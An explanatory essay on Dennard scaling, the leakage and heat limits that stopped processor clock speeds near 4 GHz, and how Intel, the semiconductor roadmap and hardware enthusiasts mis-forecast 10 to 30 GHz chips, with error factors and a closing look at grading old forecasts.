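Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out what happens to this power when transistors shrink. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues, 1974), they divided every length in a transistor, including the thickness of its insulating layer, by the same factor k. They also divided the voltage by k and multiplied the concentration of impurities in the silicon by k.

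| Quantity | Reason | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Lengths and voltage | chosen by the designer | 1/k |
| Electric field | voltage / distance | 1 |
| Capacitance | area / insulator thickness | 1/k |
| Current | same current per micron of width, less width | 1/k |
| Switching delay | capacitance × voltage / current | 1/k |
| Frequency | 1 / delay | k |
| Power per circuit | C · V² · f = (1/k) · (1/k²) · k | 1/k² |
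| Area per circuit | length × width | 1/k² |
| Power per unit area | power / area | 1 |

Each circuit's power use falls by the same factor as its area, so a chip of fixed size can hold k² times as many circuits and run them k times as fast without giving off more heat.

Dennard and colleagues tested this with k = 5. They made one transistor with an insulator 1,000 ångströms thick and another with an insulator 200 ångströms thick, then measured the current each carried at different voltages. When they rescaled both axes by five, the curves nearly coincided, though the researchers thought the exact match in current was partly luck.

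According to the National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012), the scaling factor k was typically 1.4 per manufacturing generation. That doubles the number of circuits and raises the clock speed by 40 percent.

### Why chips got hotter anyway

Manufacturers never followed the rule exactly. They kept the supply at 5 volts through the late 1980s and early 1990s because the rest of the computer was built around that voltage. With V fixed, a circuit's power stays the same, since (1/k) · 1 · k = 1, while its area still shrinks by a factor of k². The heat from each square millimetre therefore doubles every generation.

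Clock speeds also rose faster than the rule predicted. In *Design Challenges of Technology Scaling* (1999), Shekhar Borkar, who ran Intel's circuit research laboratory, found that the frequency of Intel's processors had doubled every generation instead of rising by about 43 percent. He attributed the difference partly to faster circuits and partly to designs that did less work in each clock cycle.

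Those designs relied on pipelining, which splits the work on an instruction into stages, as on a conveyor belt. The clock can run only as fast as the slowest stage allows, so splitting that stage in two makes a faster clock possible. Overclock3D's *Intel discusses the difficulties of increasing CPU frequencies* explains that this gets harder once the stages are nearly equal in length, because designers then have to split many of them to gain anything.

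Gelsinger calculated that clock speeds rose 50-fold over the 1990s, with a factor of about 13 coming from the manufacturing process and 4 from pipelining and other design changes. Dimensions shrank only 5.6-fold over the same period, so the process alone increased speed by more than twice as much as Dennard scaling would have.

In 1999 Fred Pollack, the head of Intel's microprocessor research, compared the rule with what he expected from each coming generation. The figures below are based on his *New Microarchitecture Challenges in the Coming Generations of CMOS Process Technologies* and are for the same circuits moved to a newer process.

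| Multiplied by, per generation | Dennard scaling | Pollack's expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Voltage | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Frequency | 1.4 | 2 |
| Power | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Area | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Power per unit area | 1 | 1.8 |

Pollack's range was 1.3 to 1.8. Even at 1.3, heat per unit area more than doubles in three generations.

### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when the voltage on its gate passes a threshold. Below the threshold some current still leaks through, and this leakage falls exponentially as the gate voltage drops. How steeply it falls depends on the temperature and hardly at all on the transistor's size. In *Scaling, Power and the Future of CMOS*, the Stanford engineer Mark Horowitz gives this as the reason voltage scaling ended.

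In Borkar's example, a transistor has a threshold of 450 millivolts, and at 30 °C its current falls tenfold for every 80 millivolts the gate voltage drops below that threshold. Dividing the threshold by 1.4, as Dennard scaling requires, lowers it by 129 millivolts and multiplies the leakage by about 40 in one generation.

Borkar assumed a smaller reduction in threshold voltage, 15 percent per generation, with leakage per micron of transistor width rising fivefold. Total transistor width on a chip also grew by about 50 percent per generation, while the supply voltage fell by 30 percent. The power lost to leakage therefore grew about fivefold per generation (5 × 1.5 × 0.7), or more than a hundredfold in three. Heat also increases leakage. At 100 °C, cutting the current tenfold took 100 millivolts, which implies roughly 13 times as much leakage as at 30 °C.

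Lowering the supply voltage without also lowering the threshold would have made chips slower, because a transistor's speed depends on how far the supply exceeds the threshold. The supply voltage levelled off at around one volt. Keast (2006), in slides from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, calculated that the drop from 5 volts to 1 had by itself cut power 25-fold. The projected fall to 0.5 volts over the next fifteen years would cut it by only another factor of four.

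Current also leaked through the insulating layer under the gate, which was only about three atoms thick in Intel's experimental transistors. In November 2001, Intel announced a different insulating material that reduced this leakage more than 10,000-fold (Intel, 2001), and the material reached its products in 2007. No new material reduced leakage below the threshold by a similar amount.

If the voltage stays fixed while transistors shrink by a factor of k, a square millimetre holds k² times as many circuits, each with 1/k of the capacitance, so it produces k times the heat at the same clock speed. To keep the heat constant with every circuit busy, designers would have had to slow the clock by about 30 percent per generation. They avoided this by filling much of the chip with cache memory, which Pollack estimated produces a tenth as much heat per unit area as logic, and by leaving more circuits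 idle at any moment.

More cooling would not have raised clock speeds much. By 2007 processor power had settled at around 120 watts because of the cost of packaging and cooling. At the same voltage, a chip that draws 120 watts at 3.8 GHz would draw 316 watts at 10 GHz, but it would probably need a higher voltage to run that fast.

### Intel's forecasts of 10 to 30 GHz

The earliest 10 GHz forecast was the most cautious. A French news post, *Le processeur 10 Ghz ... n'est pas pour tout de suite*, reported on 27 July 2000 that Intel expected such a processor in 2011. To get there from the 1 GHz chips of 2000, clock speed would have had to double every 3.3 years, which the post noted was slower than a doubling every eighteen months. The evidence for this forecast is second-hand, unlike that for most of the later ones.

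In December 2000 Intel announced an experimental transistor 30 nanometres in size. In its press release, reposted the same day in Miller (2000), *Intels 30 nanometer(s) transistor*, Intel promised 10 GHz processors "within the next five to 10 years", meaning between 2005 and 2010. The better-known date of 2005 comes from an AnandTech headline, *10GHz by 2005 running at < 1 volt*. The article itself gave a forecast of 8 to 10 GHz in five years. Because 2005 was the early end of Intel's range, it is unfair to judge Intel on that date alone.

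The forecasts then became bolder. In February 2001, Gelsinger predicted 20 to 30 GHz for 2010. In June, Intel (2001) announced that a 20-nanometre transistor would allow speeds "approaching 20 gigahertz" in about 2007. Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* (2014) quotes an April 2002 forecast of 30 GHz for 2010 by Gelsinger, who was by then Intel's chief technology officer.

The table compares these forecasts with the highest clock speed any Intel desktop chip had reached by the target year. It also gives the error factor against the fastest chip from any manufacturer, which from 2007 on was an IBM server or mainframe processor. Intel's chips reached the speeds listed for 2010 and 2011 only in short bursts under light load, so using those speeds makes the forecasts look slightly more accurate.

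| Forecast made | Forecast | Intel desktop record by then | Error factor | Error factor, any maker | Growth-rate error, Intel (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2000 | 10 GHz in 2011 | 3.9 GHz | 0.39 | 0.52 | −9 |
| December 2000, early end | 10 GHz in 2005 | 3.8 GHz | 0.38 | 0.38 | −19 |
| December 2000, late end | 10 GHz in 2010 | 3.9 GHz | 0.39 | 0.52 | −9 |
| February 2001 | 20–30 GHz in 2010 | 3.9 GHz | 0.13–0.20 | 0.17–0.26 | −18 to −23 |
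| June 2001 | 20 GHz in 2007 | 3.8 GHz | 0.19 | 0.24 | −28 |
| April 2002 | 30 GHz in 2010 | 3.9 GHz | 0.13 | 0.17 | −26 |

The 10 GHz forecasts have almost the same error factor whatever their date, because clock speeds barely changed between 2005 and 2011. The growth-rate error differs more between them.

The date errors are still growing. As of 2026, the desktop record is 6.2 GHz, set by Intel's Core i9-14900KS of 2024, which reaches that speed only in short bursts. Its base speed is 3.2 GHz, slower than the fastest Pentium 4. The forecast for 2011 is off by at least 15 years and the one for 2005 by at least 21. Peak speeds rose by about 2.3 percent a year from 2005 to 2026. At that rate they would reach 10 GHz in the late 2040s, but even this slow growth may not continue.

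*The Increase In Chip Speed Is Accelerating, Not Slowing* (Markoff, 2002) reported that Intel had run part of a processor at 10 GHz in a laboratory at room temperature. The corresponding part of a 2.2 GHz Pentium 4 ran at 4.4 GHz, twice the speed of the chip as a whole. At the same ratio, a chip containing the 10 GHz part would have run at 5 GHz.

The power formula also gave reason for doubt at the time. The fact sheet that Intel supplied in December 2000, reprinted in AnandTech's *Facts from Intel*, compares the future chip with the Pentium 4:

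| | Pentium 4 | 10 GHz chip | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 42 million | 400 million | 9.5 |
| Clock speed | 1.5 GHz | 10 GHz | 6.7 |
| Voltage | 1.7 V | 0.85 V (AnandTech's estimate) | 0.5 |
| Line width | 0.18 microns | 0.07 microns | 0.39 |

If capacitance per transistor shrinks with line width, switching power is multiplied by 9.5 × 0.39 × 0.5² × 6.7, or about 6. Yet the fact sheet lists "significantly less power than today's processors" among the new chip's advantages. Even if all the extra transistors went into cache and used a tenth as much power as the others, the total would be about the same as the Pentium 4's, before adding any leakage. AnandTech's writer said the claim was "stretching it a bit".

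### The industry roadmap's revisions

The roadmap also included clock speeds, and its assumptions about them changed several times. The researcher Sebastian Nickel compared the editions from 2001 onwards and described the changes in a series of online comments, including *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*.

Through 2000, clock speed doubled every generation in the roadmap's model. Faster transistors and shorter pipeline stages each contributed a factor of 1.4. Engineers measure the length of a stage in inverter delays. One delay is the time an inverter, one of the simplest circuits, takes to drive four copies of itself. A clock cycle lasted 32 delays in the 180 nm generation and 24 to 26 in the next.

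From 2001, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors said that designers could not keep reducing the number of inverter delays in a clock cycle. A clean clock pulse needs at least six to eight delays, and the circuits that separate pipeline stages use up a few more. The roadmap therefore held the cycle at 12 delays from the 90 nm generation onwards. After that, clock speed would grow only as fast as transistor speed, at about 17 percent a year. The 2005 edition kept this assumption.

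The 2007 roadmap cut the long-run growth rate to about 8 percent a year, starting from 4.7 GHz. Nickel noticed that this was the first edition to include maximum allowable power among the reasons for slower growth. Heat had already been a factor, since one of the earlier reasons was that affordable packaging discouraged very deep pipelines. But deep pipelines are only one way of raising clock speed, and a fixed power budget restricts every way. The 2011 edition lowered the rate to about 4 percent, although it also measured frequency differently.

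Even the lower growth rates were too high. The next table projects clock speed to 2022 at each rate, starting from 4.7 GHz in 2007. The fastest desktop chip in 2022 reached 5.8 GHz.

| Edition | Growth per year | 4.7 GHz in 2007 becomes, by 2022 | Actual / result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 17.2% | 51 GHz | 0.11 |
| 2007 | 8% | 15 GHz | 0.39 |
| 2011 | 4% | 8.5 GHz | 0.69 |

The growth actually needed to get from 4.7 to 5.8 GHz was 1.4 percent a year.

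Nickel couldn't get the 1999 edition, but Design & Reuse (2001), a trade news site, listed some of its clock speeds. They were better than those in the edition that replaced it. The 2001 figures here come from Kahng (2002), a set of slides by Andrew Kahng, who worked on the roadmap's design chapters.

| Year | 1999 edition | 2001 edition | Intel desktop record by then | Error factor, 1999 edition | Error factor, 2001 edition |
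|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 2.1 GHz | 1.7 GHz | 2.0 GHz | 0.95 | 1.2 |
| 2005 | 4.15 GHz | 5.2 GHz | 3.8 GHz | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 2010 | – | 11.5 GHz | 3.9 GHz | – | 0.34 |
| 2016 | – | 28.8 GHz | 4.4 GHz | – | 0.15 |

The 1999 edition's forecast for 2005 was within 10 percent, while the 2001 edition's was too high by more than a third. Recent progress may have led to the higher forecast. Markoff reported that manufacturers had reduced the length of the transistor gate to 90 nanometres by then, compared with the 140 forecast in the previous roadmap. Shorter gates make transistors faster, so it seemed reasonable to expect faster clocks.

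### A failed forecast or a missed target

Nickel considered two explanations for the revisions. The roadmap may have failed to predict the end of rising clock speeds, or it may have set ambitious targets and lowered them when necessary.

The documents give some support to the idea that the numbers were targets. They describe the numbers as not necessarily "on the road to sure implementation", especially where no solution was yet known. *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2005 Edition System Drivers* (2005) states on its title page that it is for "technology assessment only". The meaning of the clock figures is also somewhat ambiguous. The 2001 tables give figures for the "on-chip local clock", and parts of the Pentium 4 ran at twice its advertised speed. If the 3.8 GHz models kept that ratio, their fastest parts ran at 7.6 GHz in 2005, well above the roadmap's 5.2 GHz.

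But the wording of the 2007 edition makes clock speed look more like a forecast than a target. In a footnote, the 2007 edition kept 17 percent as a "target" for the speed of individual transistors but lowered the "trend" for the chip's clock speed, citing the recent slowdown and the need to stay below 200 watts per chip. Peter Zeitzoff, a co-author, had also told Markoff in 2002 that "we're charting reality here", although he was talking about gate lengths.

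Intel had cancelled its planned 4 GHz Pentium 4 in October 2004 and was turning to chips with two processors, yet the 2005 edition still had clock speeds growing at 17 percent a year. The figures look out of date even if they are read as targets rather than forecasts, because a target makes sense only if companies are trying to reach it. The more charitable explanation is that clock speed had been tied to the transistor target and the 2005 edition had not yet separated them.

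Nickel asked several people in the industry this question. Most of those who answered explained the physics but did not discuss forecasting. Robert Dennard said he could not comment on "wishful thinking vs hard facts". He added that predicting the future was difficult and that betting against Moore's law had often been "a losing game".

His answer leaves the question open, but it explains why a company might plan for a clock speed it doubted. If the solution arrives and the company has not prepared for it, its competitors win. Nickel similarly concluded that the best bet depends on the payoffs as well as the probabilities. Readers outside the industry had no such reason to use optimistic figures, and some treated them as data. In Kurzweil's book on the singularity, the notes to the chart *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic* give the 2002 roadmap as the source for the years 2001 to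 2016.

### Whether anyone could have seen it coming

Dennard and his colleagues identified the leakage problem in 1974. They wrote that behaviour below the threshold "does not scale as desired", and considered cooling the transistor by the same factor k to avoid this. For k = 5, it would run at about 60 degrees above absolute zero. Semiconductor Engineering's *Dennard's Law* is therefore wrong to say that the original paper ignored leakage.

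The timing was foreseeable as well. In 1995 Dennard and two colleagues, Davari and Shahidi, published guidelines for shrinking transistors over the following nine years. Nickel reports that they didn't expect either kind of leakage to be much of a problem until 2004, the year clock speeds stalled.

In 1999, Borkar at Intel calculated how much power a processor would use if existing trends continued, with frequency doubling, voltage falling by 30 percent and chip area growing by 25 percent each generation. Power would rise from 100 watts in 1999 to about 2,000 in 2010, or to 10,000 if voltage stopped falling. In Pollack's slides from the same year, Intel's chips already produced more heat per square centimetre than a hot plate, and it would be "not too long" before they matched a nuclear reactor.

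Neither engineer concluded that clock speeds would stop rising. Borkar's main remedy was to make chips smaller, and he thought a chip 15 millimetres on a side could stay near 100 watts. The Core 2 of 2006 was smaller than that and still ran at under 3 GHz. Pollack assumed that the clock of a chip limited to 66 watts would keep rising by half each generation while its area shrank by a quarter. Applied to the 1.5 GHz Pentium 4, his assumption gives about 5 GHz three generations later, in 2006. That is a third above the 3.8 GHz record, but much closer to it than anything Intel announced in 2001.

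In his 2001 paper, Gelsinger showed that the power of future chips would become "prohibitively large" if clock speeds kept doubling every two years. He recommended several processors per chip, more cache and specialised circuits. The Register reported his remark that no one would want to carry a nuclear reactor onto a plane in a laptop. Yet he ended the paper by wrongly predicting clock speeds of 20 to 30 GHz.

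The paper suggests a reason for the forecast of 20 to 30 GHz. Gelsinger had helped write Intel's 1989 forecast, which put the clock speed of 2000 far too low, and he recalled that Intel had "clearly underestimated" the gains to come. Doubling every two years from 1.5 GHz in 2000 gives 48 GHz in 2010, so 20 to 30 GHz may have seemed sensibly cautious. The new forecast corrected for the earlier underestimate just as the conditions that had caused it were ending.

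Corcoran (2001) reported in April that the most powerful processors could use more than 1,000 watts by 2004 if nobody rethought their design. In November, Intel's director of components research called power and heat the decade's biggest issues, but still set a goal of 25 times as many transistors running ten times as fast, with no increase in power.

That goal requires each switching event to use 1/250 of the energy, if the transistors are equally active. Under Dennard scaling, energy per switching event falls by a factor of k³, so k would have to be 6.3. The Pentium 4's supply voltage would have to fall from 1.7 to 0.27 volts, well below the threshold of the transistors in Borkar's example. More cache would relax the requirement somewhat, but most of the gain would still have to come from a new kind of transistor. Design & Reuse's *Intel to describe functional blocks to enable 4.5- and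 6-GHz processors* reported that Intel was looking for one, and still gave 10 to 20 GHz as the expected speed by the end of the decade.

The best defence of the optimists is that the industry had overcome a heat problem before. In the mid-1980s, chips used circuit types that drew current even when they weren't switching, and their power consumption was rising fast. Manufacturers moved to CMOS, which draws very little current between switches, and later began to lower its voltage. The slides for *Facing the Hot Chip Challenge (Again)*, a keynote at the Hot Chips industry conference, use this history to argue that power challenges are "neither new nor fundamental". Photolithography had also outlasted many predictions of its end.

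But CMOS already existed when the industry needed it. The most useful clue for a forecaster was probably a sentence that Nickel found in both the 1995 and 2003 editions of a standard textbook on digital circuits. It warned of growing power problems and added that this time no new technology seemed to be "around the corner".

Lists of unsolved problems were less useful. The 1999 roadmap described a "Red Brick Wall", a set of requirements without known solutions that could stop further shrinking by 2005. The 2001 edition changed the possible date to 2003. Manufacturers then solved the problem of leakage through the gate insulator and shrinking continued, but leakage below the threshold voltage remained. A reader in 2001 could see that the industry needed several inventions, but would have had to study the physics of each problem to guess which ones would arrive.

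## What hardware enthusiasts predicted

Hobbyists made forecasts too, many of them in reply to Intel's. When the technology news site Geek.com reported on 26 July 2000 that Intel expected a 10 GHz processor by 2011, readers added their own predictions in the comments. Later readers copied some of these comments into other forums. The largest collection is in *Intel predicted 10ghz chips by 2011*, a thread on the forum of the review site Tom's Hardware. At least one comment links to an article from 2001, so not all of them date from July 2000, and they look roughly ten to eleven years ahead.

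Many of the comments are hopes, such as a PC that runs for months on two AAA batteries. One reader expected computing to move from desktops to game consoles, internet appliances and phones with email, which was a good forecast but included no numbers. The table lists the predictions specific enough to score.

| Forecast for 2011 | What happened by 2011 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 128 GHz, from doubling every 18 months | Intel's desktop record was 3.9 GHz | Error factor 0.03 |
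| 25 GHz | 3.9 GHz | Error factor 0.16 |
| About 1,000 arithmetic units on one chip for under $500 | Some graphics cards under $500 had about 1,500, at less than 1 GHz | Right, but only for graphics chips |
| IBM or Motorola chips near 7 GHz in a new iMac | IBM's fastest chip ran at 5.2 GHz in mainframes, and Apple had switched to Intel | Error factor 0.74 for clock speed, wrong about the iMac |
| DNA, protein or molecular computers make silicon obsolete | Computers still used silicon | Wrong |
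| Dozens of processors on a chip, working in base 10 | Intel's top desktop chip had six, working in binary | Right direction, too high |
| PCs built from tens to thousands of $1 chips, each with four processors and a gigabyte of memory, at whatever speed power allows | Four processors per chip were common and power limited their speed, but most PCs had one such chip, with separate memory | Right about processors and power, wrong about price and memory |

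A reader called Peter predicted both the 25 GHz clock speed and the 1,000 arithmetic units in the same comment, and multiplied them to get 25 trillion instructions per second. A graphics card with 1,500 units running at just under 0.9 GHz could do about 1.3 trillion simple operations per second, or 5% of the forecast. The whole shortfall came from the clock speed, since the card had more units than Peter expected.

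The Apple enthusiast who predicted a 7 GHz chip came closest on clock speed. He also argued that this chip would beat an Intel chip at 11 or even 128 GHz. His comparison was biased toward Apple, but he was right that clock speed alone doesn't determine how fast a computer is.

### Moore's law applied to clock speed

The 128 GHz forecast came from a reader called Rob. He said that under Moore's law the number of transistors doubles every eighteen months, but then he doubled the clock speed instead. Seven doublings over ten and a half years turn the 1 GHz of 2000 into 128 GHz. The mistake was common. Kopp (2000) complained in *Moore's Law*, an article from the same month, that what the media and marketing called Moore's law often bore little resemblance to the real one.

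In *Intel Promises A Cool Billion (Transistors)*, posted in October 2001 on the technology discussion site Slashdot, NevDull reported that Intel expected processors with a billion transistors running at 20 GHz within six years. One reader calculated that Moore's law required four doublings in that time, from 2 to 32 GHz, and found Intel's forecast a little disappointing.

Other readers corrected him. One applied the same four doublings to the Pentium 4's 42 million transistors and got 672 million, so Intel's billion was ahead of Moore's law, not behind it. Another noted that AMD, Intel's main competitor, had raised its clock speed by 40 percent in eighteen months with roughly the same processor design, while Intel had doubled its own over the same period only by switching to a new design. Continuing AMD's rate for six years gave 5.3 GHz. Intel's fastest desktop processor as of 2007 ran at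 3.8 GHz, so the error factor is 0.71 for that forecast and 0.12 for the 32 GHz one.

Confusing transistors with clock speed probably mattered less than it seems, though. Clock speeds had risen about 50-fold during the 1990s. Someone who understood Moore's law but extrapolated clock speed from that decade would have predicted about 74 GHz for 2011, and Rob's forecast was less than twice that. The larger mistake was assuming that clock speeds would keep rising as fast as they had in the 1990s.

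Extrapolating from a longer period would have reduced the error. In December 2000, a reader in the Tom's Hardware thread *LOW COST 10GHZ CHIPS?!?!?!* noted that processors had gone from 10 to 1,000 MHz in twenty years, and said another tenfold increase in ten would be no surprise. That gives 10 GHz in 2010 and an error factor of 0.39, which is still poor but far better than 0.03.

Over the same decade, Moore's law predicted transistor counts well. In *10GHz Processors By 2011*, a forum thread from 2010, one poster started from the Pentium 4's 42 million transistors and doubled that number every two years to get 1.34 billion. Intel's six-core desktop chip of 2010 had 1.17 billion, an error factor of 0.87.

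One forecast from the October 2001 thread shows the difference between the two trends. A reader noticed that Intel's new designs tended to arrive two or three years late but kept improving in the meantime. He gave the example of Merced, the first Itanium server chip, which Intel had planned for 1998 at about 300 MHz. He therefore expected the billion-transistor chip in 2010, running "at least somewhat faster than 20 GHz". The year was right for desktop chips, although an Itanium had passed a billion transistors in 2006. His clock speed was at least five times too high.

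Readers could also confuse the speed of a transistor with the speed of a chip. In November 2001, a commenter under Slashdot's *Intel Cites Breakthrough In Transistor Design* feared that such stories would lead people to expect a "1000 GHz Pentium 7". A chip runs far slower than its individual transistors can switch, because signals have to pass through a chain of transistors in each clock cycle.

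### Forecasts based on heat and parallel processors

Posters in the December 2000 thread at Tom's Hardware disagreed about how fast clock speeds would rise. One, called girish, did not expect more than 5 GHz before 2006. He thought 2 to 3 GHz was realistic in five years and that 10 GHz might take more than ten or twelve. Another, Charles, expected 2 to 2.5 GHz by summer 2001, up to 3 GHz by the end of that year and as much as 10 GHz in 2002.

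Charles did better over the first few months, because Intel reached 2 GHz in August 2001. But Intel was still at 2 GHz at the end of that year, and it never got near 10 GHz. The record at the end of 2005 was 3.8 GHz, so girish was right about the 5 GHz limit, though his central estimate was somewhat low. When someone told him that he would be embarrassed by his words in 2011, he answered that he would be happy to be embarrassed if he had a 12 GHz computer on his desk. He argued that the technology of the time was close to saturation, and that nobody should "pull the graph along a straight line".

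A Slashdot commenter gave an even more precise ceiling in January 2001. Replying to *10GHz Processors And Moore's Law*, a news story AntiFreeze had posted about Intel's plans, he said the plans were impossible and estimated a top speed of about 3 GHz. The 2005 record was 1.3 times his estimate, and today's 6.2 GHz is 2.1 times it. No other forecast in these threads came as close to the level at which clock speeds stalled.

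He was right about one of his two reasons, heat. The other was that a bit in a very small circuit would consist of just a few hundred electrons, so quantum effects would corrupt about one bit in every 200 billion. Another reader pointed out that designers could add circuits to detect and correct such errors, and chips kept shrinking for two decades without hitting this limit. In the same comment, which Slashdot's readers scored 2 out of 5, he also predicted that the future lay in parallel processing and DNA, and he was right about parallel processing.

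Several people in the same thread expected parallelism for better reasons. One thought manufacturers would respond to the difficulty of cooling by using several cheaper processors instead of a single one at the limit of what was possible, and that programmers would adapt. Another recommended specialised hardware and pointed to video cards, which already drew three-dimensional graphics much faster than a general processor could. Others objected that most desktop programs are hard to divide among processors.

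Even the doubters often took 10 GHz for granted. In a Geek.com comment preserved in the 2010 thread, one commenter warned of excessive heat and of radio interference inside the chip, and proposed massive multiprocessing as the answer, but still imagined "multiple 10-GHz chips". The reader who predicted dozens of processors on a chip wrote that clock speeds might "only" be 10 GHz by then. Intel's number seems to have pulled estimates toward it even among people who had good reasons to reject it.

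Those who understood the obstacles best tended not to forecast a speed. An anonymous commenter in the October 2001 discussion described in detail the problems of packaging a 10 GHz chip. He wrote that signals on neighbouring wires would interfere with each other, that up to 30 percent of the connections on some packages already supplied power, and that power consumption would "skyrocket". He forecast no speed or date, so his comment can't be given an error factor, unlike the forecast from the person who multiplied 2 GHz by sixteen.

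A Geek.com reader wrote that technical journals had been announcing absolute limits on transistors since the 1970s, and that clever new devices had overcome every one. This argument from past experience was reasonable, and it continued to hold for transistor counts. It failed for clock speed because earlier gains had depended partly on lowering the voltage, and voltage reductions were about to stop. In January 2005, Slashdot's *Where's My 10 Ghz PC?* complained that its submitter had got only a 2 GHz machine with two processors for Christmas.

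### Forecasts with probabilities

Unlike these people, participants in an online forum's prediction threads around New Year 2010 and 2011 said how confident they were.

In the first thread, one participant gave an 80 percent chance that the lull in processor speed would end. He expected a consumer processor that did sequential integer arithmetic four times as fast as a 3 GHz Xeon, a server chip of the time. The list containing this forecast opens with "By the end of 2013", which appears to be the deadline for all its items.

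In sequential work, each step needs the result of the one before, so extra processors don't help. A participant in the thread worked out that the forecast would require either a 12 GHz clock or arithmetic circuits that ran much faster than the rest of the processor. Intel had already tried the second option on a smaller scale in the Pentium 4.

Neither happened by 2013. For simple arithmetic that takes one cycle per step, even a chip running at today's record of 6.2 GHz is only about twice as fast as the old Xeon.

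The second forecast was a 95 percent probability that the "wall of 3 to 4 GHz" for the basic clock speed of consumer computers would last through 2011, and it did. Another participant noted that such forecasts were easy because the mainstream processors of 2011 were already in development.

One outcome each is very weak evidence that the second forecaster was better than the first. An event with an 80 percent chance fails to happen one time in five. Suppose that, before the outcome is known, the first forecaster is equally likely to be well calibrated, so that 80 percent of such forecasts come true, or overconfident, so that only half do. A failure has a probability of 0.2 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so after one failure the odds are 2.5 to 1 that he is overconfident, a probability of about 71 percent.

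The second forecaster's success is even weaker evidence about his calibration. Suppose he is equally likely to be well calibrated or overconfident, and that if he is overconfident, his 95 percent forecasts come true only 80 percent of the time. One success then raises the probability that he is well calibrated from 50 to 54 percent. To tell the two cases apart reliably, a grader would need dozens of forecasts on questions that don't all depend on the same trend.

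A third participant put the chance of multi-core chips "running at many times current speeds" by 2011 or 2012 at nearly 100 percent, partly because researchers had proposed replacing copper wires with graphene. If he meant clock speed, he was wrong, and his failure is much more informative than that of the 80 percent forecast, because a 99 percent forecast should fail only once in a hundred times. But he could say he meant the combined speed of all the cores. The 80 percent forecast was more specific, since it named the chip, the task and the factor.

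### Forecasters who graded themselves

Coffee, the columnist whose 1995 forecast of an 870 MHz processor turned out too low, also predicted how much work the processor would do. He wrote that the chip he found in 2006 did seven times as much as he had predicted and was almost twelve times better for the price, but his own figures don't support this.

He had predicted a chip 42 times as fast as a 66 MHz Intel 486, including about three times as much work per clock cycle. The 2006 chip had two cores at 2 GHz, each of which he credited with 1.6 times the 486's work per cycle. It was therefore 2,000/66 × 2 × 1.6 = 97 times as fast as the 486, or 2.3 times the forecast. He seems to have left out the gain in work per cycle already in his forecast. The chip cost $320 instead of the predicted $790, so it did about 5.7 times as much work per dollar as he had predicted.

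The forecast was also low partly because of how he extrapolated. In the same talk, he predicted that a home internet connection would reach 610 kilobits per second by 2005. Modems had gone from 1,200 to 9,600 bits per second between 1987 and 1992, an eightfold increase in five years. Two more eightfold increases give 614,000 bits per second, which matches his forecast, but at that rate modems would reach that speed in 2002. Continuing the trend to 2005 gives 2.1 megabits per second. His connection in 2006 ran at about 2.4 megabits per second.

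The processor forecast appears to have the same problem. Its clock speed and price both match ten years of growth from the 486, whose price dated from 1993. Two more years at the same rate would have raised the clock speed from 870 MHz to about 1,450 MHz. Coffee concluded, quoting Bill Gates, that people underestimate what will happen in ten years. His example supports this less than he thought, and the Geek.com readers overestimated the following decade's progress.

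A more recent essay on chip scaling, from late 2021, argued that transistors still had plenty of room to shrink. It claimed that transistor density had doubled every 2.5 years for half a century. At that rate, density should have tripled over the next four years. When the author reviewed the essay about four years later, the densest chips had improved by only about 35 percent, an error factor of 0.45.

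That probably makes the trend look somewhat worse than it was. The chip at the starting point, Apple's M1, was denser than the trend line, and a new manufacturing generation was already in production but not yet in any product. The author judged that density was below trend, but not much further below than it had often been just before a new generation. The retrospective also reports that the industry roadmap had moved its expected date for a half-pitch of 8 nm from 2028 to 2033. The author couldn't decide whether this showed that shrinking had reached a limit or that manufacturers had found easier ways to improve their chips.

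The essay's clearest miss was on-chip memory, where the author admitted underestimating how serious the slowdown in memory cells would become. Conventional main memory did slightly better than the essay had suggested, doubling in density about once a decade. Little more was heard about most of the new memory technologies that the essay had called promising. Having ten candidates helped less than the author had expected, because each was so likely to fail.

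The essay was right that spending on AI computers could grow enormously. The author imagined someone spending $10 billion to train a single model but explicitly gave no date, which made the prediction hard to get wrong. The retrospective covers eleven claims and leaves about half undecided, some because they were too speculative to judge and others because AI chips had improved so much that the effect of smaller transistors was hard to isolate. The author was candid about the misses, but that doesn't make the vague claims easier to grade.

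A reader of the 2021 essay made an easier forecast to check, giving a 65 percent chance that standard AI processors would do ten times as many operations per joule by 2028 and a 10 percent chance of a hundredfold gain. He later split the tenfold gain into a factor of two from better transistors and a factor of five from better circuits for multiplying matrices, the main calculation in AI. The essay's author was more pessimistic because transistor density was not on course to rise tenfold by then, and energy efficiency usually improves more slowly than density.

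According to an estimate the author got from an AI model, efficiency had risen about 2.9-fold by the time of the retrospective and would be up about eightfold by 2028 if the trend continued. If the 2.9-fold gain took the full four years since the forecast, the same rate gives only about 6.5-fold by the end of 2028. Both figures fall short of the predicted tenfold gain. The forecast could still come true, because it doesn't specify the number format, and chips do more operations per joule on shorter numbers. The forecaster had expected much of the gain to come from such low-precision circuits, so it would be unfair to exclude them entirely.

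### Which old forecasts get graded

Coffee and the essay's author graded their own predictions, but other people chose which of the Geek.com readers' comments to revisit, mostly to laugh at them. In a thread opened by HoLoDreaM (2011), a poster demanded "the 128GHz processor as predicted by Rob", with a hundred cores. Users made similar jokes in *10GHz processors in 2011* and in *R&D*, a thread qubit started in late 2011. One person's favourite in *R&D* was the first Geek.com comment, which warned that AMD would beat Intel if 10 GHz was the best Intel could do.

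So the surviving comments are probably worse than average. Nobody would have had a reason to copy a comment like "maybe 4 GHz, because of heat" eleven years later. The table of Geek.com forecasts shows what kinds of mistakes people made, but not how often.

Grading every thread from a given period avoids this problem, and language models have made it cheap. Karpathy (2025), in *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight*, collected all 930 front-page discussions from December 2015 (30 a day for 31 days) on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. His program sent each article and all its comments to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Thinking, with instructions to find out what had happened since, pick the most prescient and most wrong comments, and grade individual commenters from A+ to F. The run took about an hour and cost $58.

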